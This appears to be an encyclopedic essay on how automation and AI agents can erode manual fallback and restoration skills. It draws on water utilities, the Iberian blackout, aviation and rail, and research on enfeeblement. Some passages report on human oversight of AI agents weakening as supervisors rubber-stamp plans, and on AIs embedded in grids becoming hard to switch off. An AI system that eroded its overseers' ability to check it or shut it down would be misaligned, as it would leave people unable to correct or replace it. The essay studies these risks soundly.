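# Loss of manual fallback and restoration knowledge under automation

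## What manual fallback is and what it depends on

Manual fallback is the ability of people to keep a service running, perhaps at reduced output, when its automation is unavailable. Power grids, airlines, hospitals and water utilities all rely on it to some degree, and all have spent decades automating more of their daily work. Meanwhile, the people who once did the work by hand retire or fall out of practice, written procedures go out of date, and contractors remove the older equipment. AI agents are systems built on an AI model that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and little human direction. Their arrival makes it more important to know whether an organisation that hands its operations to them could lose the ability to run without them, and how hard that loss would be to reverse.

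A hypothetical water utility serves a city of 200,000. For eight years, AI agents have set its chemical doses, scheduled its pumps and handled its faults. The utility once employed forty operators and now employs six, who mostly read the agents' summaries. One evening the agents become unavailable, and they stay that way for a month. The pumps, filters and pipes still work. Can the six operators keep safe water flowing through the first night, and then for the rest of the month? If the plant has already stopped when they arrive, can they restart it?

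Real plants have not reached this point. At the Hwaseong plant in South Korea, AI runs the major treatment processes, from inlet valves and chemical dosing to filtration and energy use, according to the American Water Works Association (AWWA). But slides from the plant's owner, K-water (2025), list conventional machine-learning models such as random forests, which learn from one to three years of plant data and recalculate every one to five minutes. Such models output a valve opening or a dose, and do not work through an unfamiliar fault, as an agent might. Hwaseong also has 25 employees, according to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies advise in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that large language models "almost certainly should not"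 make safety decisions for operational technology, the hardware and software that controls physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and turbines.

A conflict could plausibly cause the month-long absence. Cybersecurity Dive quotes CISA telling infrastructure operators to assume that their telecommunications, internet, vendors and service providers will all be unreliable in a conflict. An agent that runs on a vendor's servers would depend on all of them.

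### Running a service and restarting it

The two questions about the hypothetical utility call for different abilities. Restoration knowledge is what people must know to restart a system that has stopped completely. An operator running a live plant makes small corrections, such as starting another pump when a tank is a little low, and yesterday's settings are a decent guide to today's. When the plant has stopped, she has no working state to correct. She has to know which machines need others running first, what the stoppage damaged, and when the output is safe again. Someone can run a plant well for thirty years without ever doing this, so experience running a plant is weak evidence of being able to restart it.

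Ron Trygar, who trains water operators at the University of Florida, describes in *Back to Basics* (2022) a sewage plant where staff noticed a control failure too late to keep the machines running by hand and had the harder job of restoring treatment. At about five in the afternoon, the motherboard failed in the plant's SCADA system, the computer system that control-room staff use to see and switch remote equipment. The three screens froze on their last image, which showed a healthy plant. The local controllers stopped receiving input and went dormant, and all the operating equipment stopped. Two operators on successive shifts made no walking rounds. At six the next morning, a trainee asked why the place smelled so bad and was so quiet. The plant then took more than three days to produce water fit for reuse, probably partly because it cleaned sewage with living bacteria, which need air.

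On electricity grids, the harder job is called a black start, which means starting a power station, and from it a grid, without any outside electricity supply. In the example in *Black Start*, by the US laboratory NLR, a battery starts a diesel generator, which then provides the alternating-current waveform to which other stations synchronise. CISA's planning advice, as Cybersecurity Dive reports it, likewise treats isolation (carrying on while cut off) and recovery as separate objectives.

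### What a working fallback needs

Manual fallback requires enough people with current skills and the authority to act, written procedures that match the equipment, hardware that people can operate by hand, and power and communications that don't depend on the failed system. If one of these is missing, operators tend to discover it during an emergency.

Staffing comes first because automation usually pays for itself by reducing the number of people needed. A plant that one person can supervise from a screen may need several people walking between pumps, tanks and chemical stores when the automation fails, on every shift until the outage ends. The hypothetical utility's six operators might manage a weekend of this, but a month of round-the-clock cover would be much harder.

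Manual fallback depends on staff keeping their skills current, and those skills are often simple. When a water tower's level sensors are unavailable, for example, somebody must read a pressure gauge at its base and convert the reading to a depth. Trygar gives the conversion as 2.31 feet of water for each pound per square inch, and advises utilities to teach staff the calculation in case they cannot find the chart. He also warns that where a plant has run on SCADA for a long time, operators may not know what manual operation is.

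Written procedures can make up for much of an operator's inexperience. In another of Trygar's cases, lightning wrecked a water plant's switchgear and control system while the newest and youngest operator was alone on shift. He maintained the pressure and all the chemical feeds by following the plant's written instructions, and remarked on how easy they were to follow. Trygar doesn't name the utility and tells the story to promote written procedures. One success doesn't establish how often they work, but it counts against any claim that only veterans can run a plant by hand. The instructions have to match the installed equipment, and Trygar wants utilities to revise them whenever they install something new or change a treatment step.

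Even a competent crew can't run equipment by hand if the hardware doesn't allow it. Many pumps have a switch with three positions: hand, off and automatic. The "hand" position does nothing if its signal goes through a programmable controller that has failed, so Trygar recommends wiring it directly to the relay that drives the motor. Backup equipment also needs to be independent, so that one failure doesn't disable both it and the main system. An independent backup can do the job and shares no supplier, software, power source or communications link with the main system. One example is a diesel pump with its own fuel tank and hand controls.

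Authority is the easiest requirement to overlook. Somebody on the night shift must be allowed to disconnect the automation, change a dose or warn the public without waiting for a manager who may be unreachable. In an incident checklist, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA (2024)) tells water utilities to "switch to manual operation if necessary". This instruction presupposes everything described in the preceding paragraphs.

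These requirements multiply. Score each from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully in place), and the strength of the fallback is roughly

F = people × skill × procedures × hardware × independence × authority

Because the scores are multiplied, a zero for any item makes the overall score zero, and modest shortfalls compound, so six scores of 0.9 give about 0.53. The formula is only a rough guide, because items that score above zero can partly substitute for one another, as good instructions did for experience on the night of the lightning strike. Nothing can substitute for an item at zero. For example, a skilled operator still cannot close a motorised valve that has no handwheel and no electricity.

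On 6 January 2025, the water plant in Richmond, Virginia, lost its main power feed during a winter storm, and the automatic switch that should have connected a second feed did not work. The City of Richmond puts the loss of power at about 80 minutes. Axios reported in *2 power outages, massive early flooding and more takeaways* (2025) that at least six feet of water filled the basement housing the main computer system within ten minutes, and that more kept coming for over two hours because workers could not close the valves without power. The plant had no written training manual, and the procedures it did have were more than ten years old. Several staff members described a lack of leadership and little direction on what to do, according to the local television station WTVR (2025). The region's last boil-water advisories ended on 11 January, about five days after the power cut, according to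 the Virginia Department of Health.

Richmond is poor evidence that automation erodes skill. State officials blamed years of neglect, according to WSLS's *‘Completely avoidable’* (2025), and the plant was so poorly maintained that inspectors found 12 "significant deficiencies", according to The Richmonder's *State will put Richmond water plant on corrective plan*. The case is better evidence of how the requirements for manual fallback interact. Staffing, training, procedures, backup power and direction all fell short together, presumably because the same neglect had weakened them. The chance that a fallback works may therefore vary widely across utilities, with well-kept plants meeting every requirement and neglected ones failing several.

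### How the pieces go missing

A single power failure in Richmond shut down the SCADA system and left the valves unable to close, as Davison (2025) notes in a summary for WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause disables both the main system and its backup. A utility whose reserve AI agent came from a different vendor but ran on the same underlying model as its main agent could lose both if that model became unavailable.

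The loss of skills is harder to notice. Skill decay is the decline of a learned skill during a period without practice. An operator who set chlorine doses by hand every day until 2018, but not since, may hesitate over the order of the steps. Deskilling is the loss of skill in a person or a workforce because a machine has taken over the task, and it can happen without anyone forgetting anything. If recruits never learn hand dosing because the agents already do it, the utility loses the skill when the last person who has it leaves. CISA and its partners list this as a risk of AI, warning that staff who rely heavily on it may lose the manual skills they need during AI failures or system outages. They give no measurements of how often or how quickly this happens.

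Veterans may not be able to pass on all their skill by writing everything down before they leave. The standard reason, given by the philosopher Michael Polanyi, is that some knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it but cannot fully write it down. They usually learn it by working beside someone who has it. A pump mechanic who can hear that a bearing is failing, but cannot say what he hears, has tacit knowledge. Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension*, reissued by the University of Chicago Press in 2009, contains the best-known summary of the idea, "we can know more than we can tell".

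Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, made the point with a bicycle. To stay upright, a rider who tips to one side must steer towards that side along a curve whose radius r is proportional to the square of her speed v divided by the angle of imbalance a:

r ∝ v²/a

Few cyclists could state this rule, and Polanyi claims that a beginner who memorises it will still fall off. He says much the same of a driving manual. Someone who has learned it by heart starts learning to drive when they sit at the wheel and try out the operations it describes.

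The case of the young operator who coped by following instructions probably fits Polanyi's argument fairly well. He already held an operator's licence, so he had some practical knowledge to help him use the instructions, and he was keeping a plant running, not restarting it from cold. Polanyi's argument gives a reason to doubt that a complete set of manuals amounts to a fallback when the people using them have never touched the equipment, though it doesn't measure how much of any particular job is tacit.

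In *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), Jonathan Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, calls fallbacks that exist only on paper "fictional". He sorts a firm's AI dependencies into three classes. A dependency is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or provider within acceptable effort and time, degradable if the service could drop back to a manual process or simple fixed rules, and irreducible if neither is possible. In one of his worked examples, a firm uses an AI assistant for customer queries and keeps a contact centre with enough staff to handle them if the assistant fails. The dependency is degradable for as long as the centre keeps those staff. If managers reduce the staff because the assistant is doing well, the dependency moves closer to irreducible even though the AI hasn't changed. Shelby's examples are stylised, and he does not estimate how many real fallbacks are fictional.

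### How long is too long

Whether a missing fallback matters depends on the maximum tolerable outage and the rebuild time. Maximum tolerable outage is how long a service can be down before the harm becomes unacceptable. Rebuild time is how long it takes to recreate a lost capability, including training people and replacing equipment. UK financial regulators require banks to set a limit similar to the first, which Shelby describes as an "impact tolerance", the maximum tolerable duration or extent of disruption for each important service.

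An organisation can let a capability lapse and rebuild it on demand only if rebuilding takes less time than the longest outage it can tolerate. Suppose the hypothetical city can go three days without safe water, and a new operator needs a year of working beside an experienced one. Hiring on the first morning of the outage would then be too late, and training would probably take longer than a year if no experienced operator were left to teach. Rebuild times for real capabilities are harder to estimate than in this example.

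### Three views, and where they part

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automating a task takes away the practice people need to take over when the machine fails. On this view, the hypothetical utility's operators lose their skills because the system works well, and good intentions will do little to prevent this.

A second view is that better automation should replace manual fallback. People make mistakes too, and the Tokyo Metropolitan Government lists preventing human error among the aims of the AI at Hwaseong. Richmond's repairs are partly consistent with this view. The city reports on its *2025 Water Crisis* page that it has given the filter valves a battery supply with a duplicate as backup, and the SCADA system its own battery, so that the valves close automatically when the power fails. If machines can serve as truly independent backups for other machines, paying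 people to practise an inferior method looks like a waste.

The third view is that rules and practice can keep manual fallback working. CISA takes this view in *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, where it tells operators to practise and maintain the ability to run their systems by hand, and to test standby systems routinely. Shelby agrees that a fallback can remain usable, provided the firm staffs it, keeps its people competent and exercises it often enough.

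Much of this disagreement is about things that could be measured. If unused skills fade within months and only frequent practice maintains them, acting on the third view becomes expensive; if an annual drill is enough, the first view looks too pessimistic. It also matters how much of experts' knowledge remains after they retire, and whether organisations maintain old equipment once they no longer need it every day. How organisations have fared when suddenly forced back to manual work is relevant to all three views. The second view depends heavily on whether backup systems fail independently in practice, and on whether AI agents can restart a service that has stopped completely, including the computers and networks the agents themselves run on.

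## The view that automation removes its own backup

The pessimistic view is about forty years older than AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. It describes a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and tries to replace him with automation. The operator is left with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tend to be rare and awkward, such as dealing with an unfamiliar fault or starting up after a stoppage. Nobody chose them to suit a person's abilities, and the designer may have given little thought to helping the operator do them.

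Operators still have to take control when the automation fails. Bainbridge cites studies of operators moving a process from one steady level to another. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the output moved smoothly, while inexperienced operators made it swing above and below the target. She writes that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of when to adjust and by how much, so a veteran who has spent years watching a screen may control the plant like a beginner. If one of the six operators at the hypothetical utility raises the chlorine dose by hand and the reading starts to swing, she can't easily tell whether a faulty pump or her own adjustments are the cause. She also needs more skill than on an ordinary day, because something has usually gone wrong before she takes over.

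Diagnosing a fault takes knowledge of how the plant behaves. Bainbridge claims that people build this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, and that they recall it well only if they use it often. She adds that classroom teaching without practical exercises is mostly forgotten. The first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand, and she writes that the automated systems are "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". She reports this as a concern in the field and gives no data on a second generation of operators.

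An operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that research on automation treats this awareness as separate from practised skill. In a month-long outage, the six operators would struggle with lost awareness mostly on the first night, but with lost skill until they relearned it.

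Monitoring the automation is also hard. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even motivated people could not effectively watch a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm has failed. If engineers installed the computer because it processes more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

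### Why better reliability makes the problem worse

Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, "may need the greatest investment in human operator training". Suppose the hypothetical utility had kept five shift crews. If its automation failed once a month, each crew would take over two or three times a year. If it failed once in ten years, each crew would take over about once in fifty years, longer than most careers.

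Years without failures also weaken the case for paying for a backup. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a firm that decides how much of a job to route through a worker who is less productive than its AI. Involving the worker lowers output now but builds skill for later. If workers can't change employers, the firm's only reason to involve them is that the AI might fail, and that reason weakens as the AI becomes more reliable.

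In the model, greater reliability does not always reduce skill. People learn best alongside a system that mostly works but occasionally fails, so the firm may involve them most when reliability is intermediate. Workers who are free to leave also prefer jobs that build their skills, which gives the firm a reason to involve them unrelated to outages. These results describe a profit-seeking firm under the model's assumptions, and actual firms may behave differently. Because a water utility's customers bear much of the harm from an outage, a utility that weighed only its own losses would probably spend too little on manual fallback from the city's point of view.

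Reliable automation can also make failures more surprising. Bainbridge points out that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so nobody sees the trend until it is out of control. For example, if a pump were wearing out, the agents might run a second pump for longer each week, and the pressure on the operators' screen would stay level until there was no spare capacity left.

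A more reliable system may still do less harm overall. Going from one failure a month to one in ten years cuts failures by a factor of 120. If each monthly failure interrupts the water supply for half an hour, the interruptions add up to 60 hours over the decade. The reliable system causes more hours of interruption only if its single failure lasts longer than that, which seems unlikely if the operators can still run the plant by hand, but quite possible if they can't. Total hours also understate the harm of a long outage, because a city can cope with 120 short interruptions more easily than with two and a half days without water. The reliability paradox is therefore strongest for services where an outage would be short with manual fallback and very long without it.

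### The argument applied to AI agents

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make a version of this argument about the person who supervises an agent and approves its actions. They write, "Oversight degrades the overseer." In their account, the agent produces plans and reports faster than she can read them and keeps asking for permission, so she starts approving out of habit. Her ability to judge the work then fades because she has stopped exercising it.

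Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop that was absent from the machines Bainbridge described in 1983. Developers often train AI models on human feedback. If they count a tired supervisor's quick approvals as successes, training could favour confident, easily skimmed plans, which would make careful checking rarer still. Their position paper takes its evidence from other people's studies, including one in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. Such studies are evidence of weaker checking, but they do not show that a whole team has lost the ability to run a service by hand.

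*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) offers a different kind of support by mapping scenarios of what could go wrong with workplace agents. In 1,420 of them (17.0%), workers stop questioning or checking what the agent produces. That share measures how common the worry is in the collection, not how often it happens at work. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) repeats the generational step, again as an argument rather than a finding. It argues that if AI generates the ideas and drafts the text, junior staff miss the work through which they would have developed tacit judgement.

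Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, examines what remains after an organisation withdraws an AI system. He argues that managers often expect the old abilities to return on their own, but may find that they have too few skilled staff, that tacit knowledge has been lost and that people no longer trust their own judgement. He calls this "capability debris". He uses "procedural debris" for routines that still assume the system is there. At the hypothetical utility, an example might be a form for changing the chlorine dose that nobody can complete without the agent's risk score.

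Neither of Frimpong's two main cases shows a loss of skill. Amazon built an experimental recruiting tool between 2014 and 2017 and dropped it because it was biased against women. Frimpong acknowledges that no independent account describes how the tool affected recruiters' judgement afterwards. The Dutch tax authority's fraud-detection algorithm is much better documented. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. But the record concerns harm to families, lost public trust and slow compensation, and doesn't show that officials forgot how to assess claims. His evidence of skill loss comes from earlier research, including a study of an accounting firm that withdrew its automation.

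Several of these works cite Bainbridge for the central mechanism, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) also relies on existing literature, without new data, when it lists "capability erosion" as one of six groups of risks. Still, the repetition suggests that researchers in quite different fields find the argument plausible.

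### From one plant to a whole society

Writers on catastrophic risk extend the argument from operators to humanity in general, usually under the name "enfeeblement". In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Critch and Krueger use the word for people becoming physically or mentally weaker because of help or interference from AI. They worry that a weakened society might mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from earlier generations, and want someone to track measures such as numeracy, attention span and working memory so that a decline would be noticeable. Those measures would miss most of what manual fallback requires, since the utility's operators could have excellent memories and still not know how to dose chlorine by hand.

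*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) describes the mechanism more fully. It argues that companies that refuse to replace people with AI lose out to competitors that do. As problems grow faster and more complex, relying even more on AI becomes the only workable response, and people have little reason to learn skills they will not use. The paper calls this "a gradual slide into dependence" that ends with humanity having lost its know-how and being unable to do without the machines. It also suggests that once AIs are embedded in power grids, many people may not accept the drawbacks of keeping them easy to switch off. The paper supports its case with reasoning and illustrations, including a comparison with the film *WALL-E*, but offers no measurements of lost skill.

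According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), enfeeblement develops through choices that each make sense on their own, until it is practically impossible to reverse. For example, a utility that dismisses its manual operators can probably borrow some from the next town in an emergency, but not if every utility in the region has dismissed its own.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is more about people losing influence than losing know-how. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI supplies these instead, the pressure to serve people weakens, and the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible. The paper cites, for example, labour's share of US GDP, which has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Such figures are evidence that the economy depends on people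 now, but the prediction that their influence will decline is based on argument.

People could lose influence without losing manual fallback, or the reverse. A city might keep a crew trained to run its waterworks by hand while its residents have little say over an economy run by AI. But the two losses are probably connected, because people who can keep essential services going without AI are in a better position to insist on changes to it.

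Of the paper's arguments, the one Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment" bears most directly on manual fallback. When people expect machines to take over a job, firms and individuals have less reason to invest in the skills for it. A school-leaver who thinks agents will run water plants in ten years may choose another trade, and the utility could run short of operators before it installs any agents. The prospect of automation could therefore weaken a fallback before the automation arrives, which is a stronger claim than Bainbridge's.

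Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include only feedback that makes things worse. He thinks a scenario without serious opposition is implausible, because people notice what is happening to them, organise and resist. Bainbridge's own paper includes a small example of resistance. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Doing so presumably kept up the operators' skills.

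This is a good objection to predictions of inevitable decline, though Jedlička also relies on theory and historical analogy. It is weaker where the loss is hard to see. Operators who have just lost a skill they are proud of may well resist, but their successors never had it, and while the automation works, neither those successors nor the public have much to react to.

### Which steps have to be true

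Only the loss of everyday practice follows almost by definition from automation. Operators could still practise if someone arranged it. Bainbridge suggested letting them control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that idea seemed laughable, providing a simulator. Her paper therefore supports the limited conclusion that automation ends the practice operators got from running the plant, and that a working fallback then depends on someone providing a substitute. It doesn't claim that automation must remove its own backup.

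The stronger view depends on several further empirical claims. Skills must fade quickly enough to matter before the next failure, and training must fall short of replacing what newcomers once learned on the job. Employers must decline to pay for enough practice, which the model by Singh, Ghosh and Dai makes plausible for some firms and less so for others. The service must also sometimes need a person, since the operators' lost skill would not harm the city if independent machine backups could handle every failure. For the loss to be hard to reverse, the rebuild time must exceed the maximum tolerable outage.

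### The record of earlier automation

The main objection is that industry has automated heavily since 1983 without the collapse that this reasoning seems to predict. Automation has also prevented many human errors, and a fair assessment would count these as well as the accidents it causes. People who take Bainbridge's concerns seriously can still favour more automation. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) list deskilling among six pitfalls of automation, but one of the three argues that traded control, in which the car and the driver take turns, is the most promising way to make roads safer.

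One could reasonably have replied in 1983 that the damage takes a generation to appear, but that argument is much weaker now. An operator who was 25 when Bainbridge's paper came out would be 68 in 2026, so in plants that automated early, most of the people whose skills the systems relied on have retired. If losing that generation were enough on its own to cause a collapse, those plants should have collapsed by now.

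A better reply is that early automation left operators a lot of practice. Bainbridge described plants where normal running and shutdown might be automatic while people still handled start-up and abnormal conditions, and she noted that frequent alarms gave operators plenty of experience. AI agents that also handle faults and restarts would take away both kinds of practice. Kulveit and colleagues argue similarly that, in the wider economy, earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex work, whereas AI may be able to do that work too. If this reply is right, the loss of manual fallback should be worst where automation is most complete and most reliable.

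The good record is also much weaker evidence that any particular plant could still run by hand than it is against an inevitable collapse. A plant with reliable automation can run well for twenty years with a useless fallback, because nobody needs it until the automation fails for longer than a few minutes. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) uses case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies persist. That is a better test than counting the years without a disaster, although case studies can't show how common the problem is.

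Bainbridge did not think that people should always be the backup. Some failures, such as those in certain nuclear reactors, develop within seconds, too fast for any operator to work out what is happening. She wanted a reliable automatic response for these, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

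## The view that better automation should replace manual fallback

Bainbridge's exception for failures that develop within seconds can be extended to almost everything a backup does. On this view, engineers should build a second machine to take over when the first one fails, and utilities should stop paying people to rehearse a worse method. Rehiring the 34 operators shed by the hypothetical utility would cost $3.4 million a year, at $100,000 each, mostly so that they could stand by. A few years of that money would probably buy a second control system with its own sensors and generator. Someone would have to maintain and test it, but its ability to dose chlorine wouldn't fade from lack of practice.

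People can also turn a manageable fault into a disaster. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the emergency cooling pumps started automatically, as they should have, but operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the flow. Part of the core then melted. A tired night crew running a plant by hand for the first time in years might well make similar errors.

### What brought down the Iberian grid

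The blackout of 28 April 2025, which cut off electricity to more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal, is the best recent example of people reacting too slowly. The grid had enough power, but its voltage got out of control.

On an alternating-current grid, voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth to build up electric and magnetic fields in equipment and does no useful work. By convention, engineers say that capacitors produce it and coils absorb it. If a region produces more than it absorbs, its voltage rises. Power lines do both, as Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, explains:

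reactive power produced ∝ V²  
reactive power absorbed ∝ I²

Here V is the line's voltage and I is its current. V hardly changes, so a line produces about the same amount of reactive power all day. But if the current halves, the line absorbs only a quarter as much, so lightly loaded lines raise the voltage. Operators connect large coils called shunt reactors to the grid to absorb the surplus and lower the voltage. In Spain, they switched these reactors by hand.

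Power on the grid began to swing back and forth at 12:03 p.m. and again at 12:19. Operators calmed the swings by cutting exports to France and reconnecting transmission lines (ten by Bialek's count, 11 according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026)). They also disconnected some reactors because the voltage had dipped during the swings. Each step was a reasonable response, but each also raised the voltage, because the lines now carried less current and fewer reactors were absorbing surplus reactive power.

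At 12:32 the voltage started to climb quickly. Spanish rules at the time required wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate the effect in *The Iberian Blackout* using a typical setting, at which a plant absorbs about 0.2 megavars of reactive power for each megawatt of output. Large plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts in 48 seconds, so the grid lost about 100 megavars of absorption just when it needed more.

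At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected because of the high voltage, removing 355 megawatts of generation and 165 megavars of reactive power absorption. The voltage rose again, and more plants disconnected to prevent damage, each raising the voltage further for the rest. By 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal were losing synchronization with the rest of Europe's grid, and the last link to France failed five seconds later, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

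*Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), which ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published for a 49-member expert panel, found that about 58% of reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators could not add the rest in time because only 22 seconds passed between the disconnection near Granada and the loss of step with Europe. No amount of practice would let someone notice the voltage rise, choose the right reactors and switch them that quickly.

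### How much the blackout supports the view

Grids elsewhere already switch reactors and capacitors automatically. EPRI, a US research institute for the power industry, reports in *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) that France has automated about half of its reactors and capacitors. When a fault lasted seven seconds in Sweden in 2022, 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession, which helped to prevent a collapse. *Simultaneous voltage control and frequency oscillation damping in Hydro-Québec's network* (Ghahremani, Hemsas and Blackburn, 2024) describes an automatic switching system meant to control voltage and damp oscillations together, two aims that conflicted in Spain.

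EPRI also counts more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. Operators switched one reactor in the south six times in three hours. In one ten-minute period they disconnected 17 reactors, connected five lines and changed two voltage settings on a direct-current link. Software that checks whether a grid is safe typically runs every five to fifteen minutes, so the grid could have become unsafe before the next check. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish power companies, paid for the review and had an interest in drawing attention to the grid operator's conduct. The panel had found that some conventional power stations gave less voltage support than the rules required.

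Accounts differ on how firmly the panel recommended automation. Power Magazine reports that the panel said grid operators should put their reactors under automatic control. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) says the panel asked only for detailed analysis of possible approaches, and perhaps a common European one. heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* goes well beyond reactors and says automation must replace manual interventions in the grid generally. This broader claim is probably a journalist's simplification.

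Automatic reactors might not have saved the grid on their own. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that, in the last 38 seconds, only equipment that continuously adjusts its own reactive power could have limited the voltage rise. Red Eléctrica (2025), the company that runs Spain's grid, had already argued that its reactors worked properly but could not make up for power stations that failed to adjust. The company was defending itself, but the physics seems to support it on this point. Faster switching could still have helped in the minute before those 38 seconds, and continuous adjustment is also automatic.

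But automation also helped cause the blackout. Bialek attributes the first swing to malfunctioning controls at a solar plant. Some plants were set to disconnect at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and some disconnected instantly when a short delay might have let the spike pass. Once the grid's frequency fell, an automatic scheme cut off customers to reduce demand. It worked as designed, but those customers' equipment had been absorbing reactive power, so cutting them off raised the voltage further.

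Switching the reactors by hand was the normal way of running the grid, not a fallback. The blackout is strong evidence against giving people a job that needs a response within seconds, but it provides little evidence about whether people should be able to take over a slower job when its automation is unavailable.

The panel supports the replacement view only in part. Alongside automatic voltage control, it wanted realistic black-start tests and joint restoration training at least every three years, according to Power Magazine. It also wanted voice links that would work for 24 hours without the public telephone network. People still had to restart the grid, which took up to 16 hours. Reactors are an example of why the panel might want both automation and trained operators. During a restart, grid operators commonly turn off automatic reactor switching, because on a weak, partly restored grid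 the devices can switch in and out repeatedly and make the voltage swing. Engineers have proposed controls that adapt to the strength of the grid, so this need for people may not be permanent.

Spain has since spent its effort mainly on machines. *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* (Acosta, 2026) reports that by 30 October 2026, Red Eléctrica had enabled 15 of the 32.5 gigawatts of renewable plants that could help control voltage. A €607 million proposal, described in Libertad Digital's *Red Eléctrica, que no asume culpas por el apagón, pide 607 millones* (2026), would add 28 reactors and four fast electronic compensators, among other work. Red Eléctrica expects the reactors and compensators together to save more than €400 million a year. If that estimate is right, the investment would pay for itself in about eighteen months. Machines that also do useful work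 every day therefore have an advantage over trained operators waiting for a rare emergency, who bring in no such savings.

### The safety record in the air and on rails

In the early 1960s, commercial jets had several fatal accidents per million departures. The airline association IATA counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one in six million. Cockpits became far more automated over that period, but engines, air traffic control, weather forecasting and crew training also improved, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the decline is due to automation.

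Accident counts come almost entirely from flights with two pilots on board, so they are good evidence for automation combined with manual fallback but weak evidence for automation without it. They also leave out flights on which the automation failed and the pilots landed normally, which would show how much the pilots contribute to safety.

Automatic emergency landing is closer to what the replacement view proposes, because the machine is the backup for a person. Garmin's Autoland, which US regulators first certified in 2020, can choose an airport, fly a small aircraft there and land it if the pilot cannot. It was first used in a real emergency in December 2025, when it landed a twin-engined King Air near Denver after the aircraft lost cabin pressure. One landing shows that the system can work, but is too little evidence to estimate how often it will. The aircraft's engines and controls were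 still working, whereas a water plant's backup may have to cope with broken equipment.

On railways, some of the best evidence for automation comes from accidents it could have prevented. In July 2013, a train near Santiago de Compostela entered a bend with an 80 km/h limit at 179 km/h, and about 80 people died. The driver had been on the phone, and no automatic system enforced the limit at the bend. Automation can also replace the driver. Lille opened a driverless metro in 1983, and dozens of cities now have one.

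Metros are an unusually easy case, though. The trains run on closed tracks, often behind platform doors, and can stop in response to most faults. Water operators can't respond to faults by shutting off the supply, because that is the harm they are trying to prevent. Metro companies also tend to keep staff who can board a stranded train and drive it by hand.

In June 2009, the Washington metro's automatic control failed to detect a stopped train, and another train ran into it, killing nine people. The metro then ran its trains manually for about fifteen years, which it could do only because it still had drivers. A system with no manual fallback would have had to close or keep relying on the equipment that had just failed.

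### A second machine in place of the operators

The hypothetical utility could replace manual fallback in two ways. It could keep a second AI agent from another supplier, ready to take over if the first became unavailable, or it could keep simpler conventional control software. That software could, for example, start a pump when a tank falls below a set level and add chlorine in proportion to the flow. It would waste energy and handle unusual faults badly, but for a few weeks safe water would probably matter more to the city.

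The strongest objection to this view is common-mode failure. Suppose the main agent and its backup are each unavailable for 0.1% of the year, or nearly nine hours. If they fail independently, both are down together for 0.001 × 0.001 of the year, or about 32 seconds. But if a tenth of the main agent's downtime has a cause that also disables the backup, both are down together for about 0.1 × 0.001 of the year, or 53 minutes, which is about 100 times as long.

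A crew of operators who took over successfully nine times out of ten would do about equally well by this measure. The choice therefore depends on whether the second machine or the crew is less likely to fail once the main agent has failed. But an average doesn't show how long each outage lasts. An average of 53 minutes a year could mean a full day without water every 27 years, and the causes most likely to disable both agents, such as a war or the withdrawal of a widely used model, could last longer than a day.

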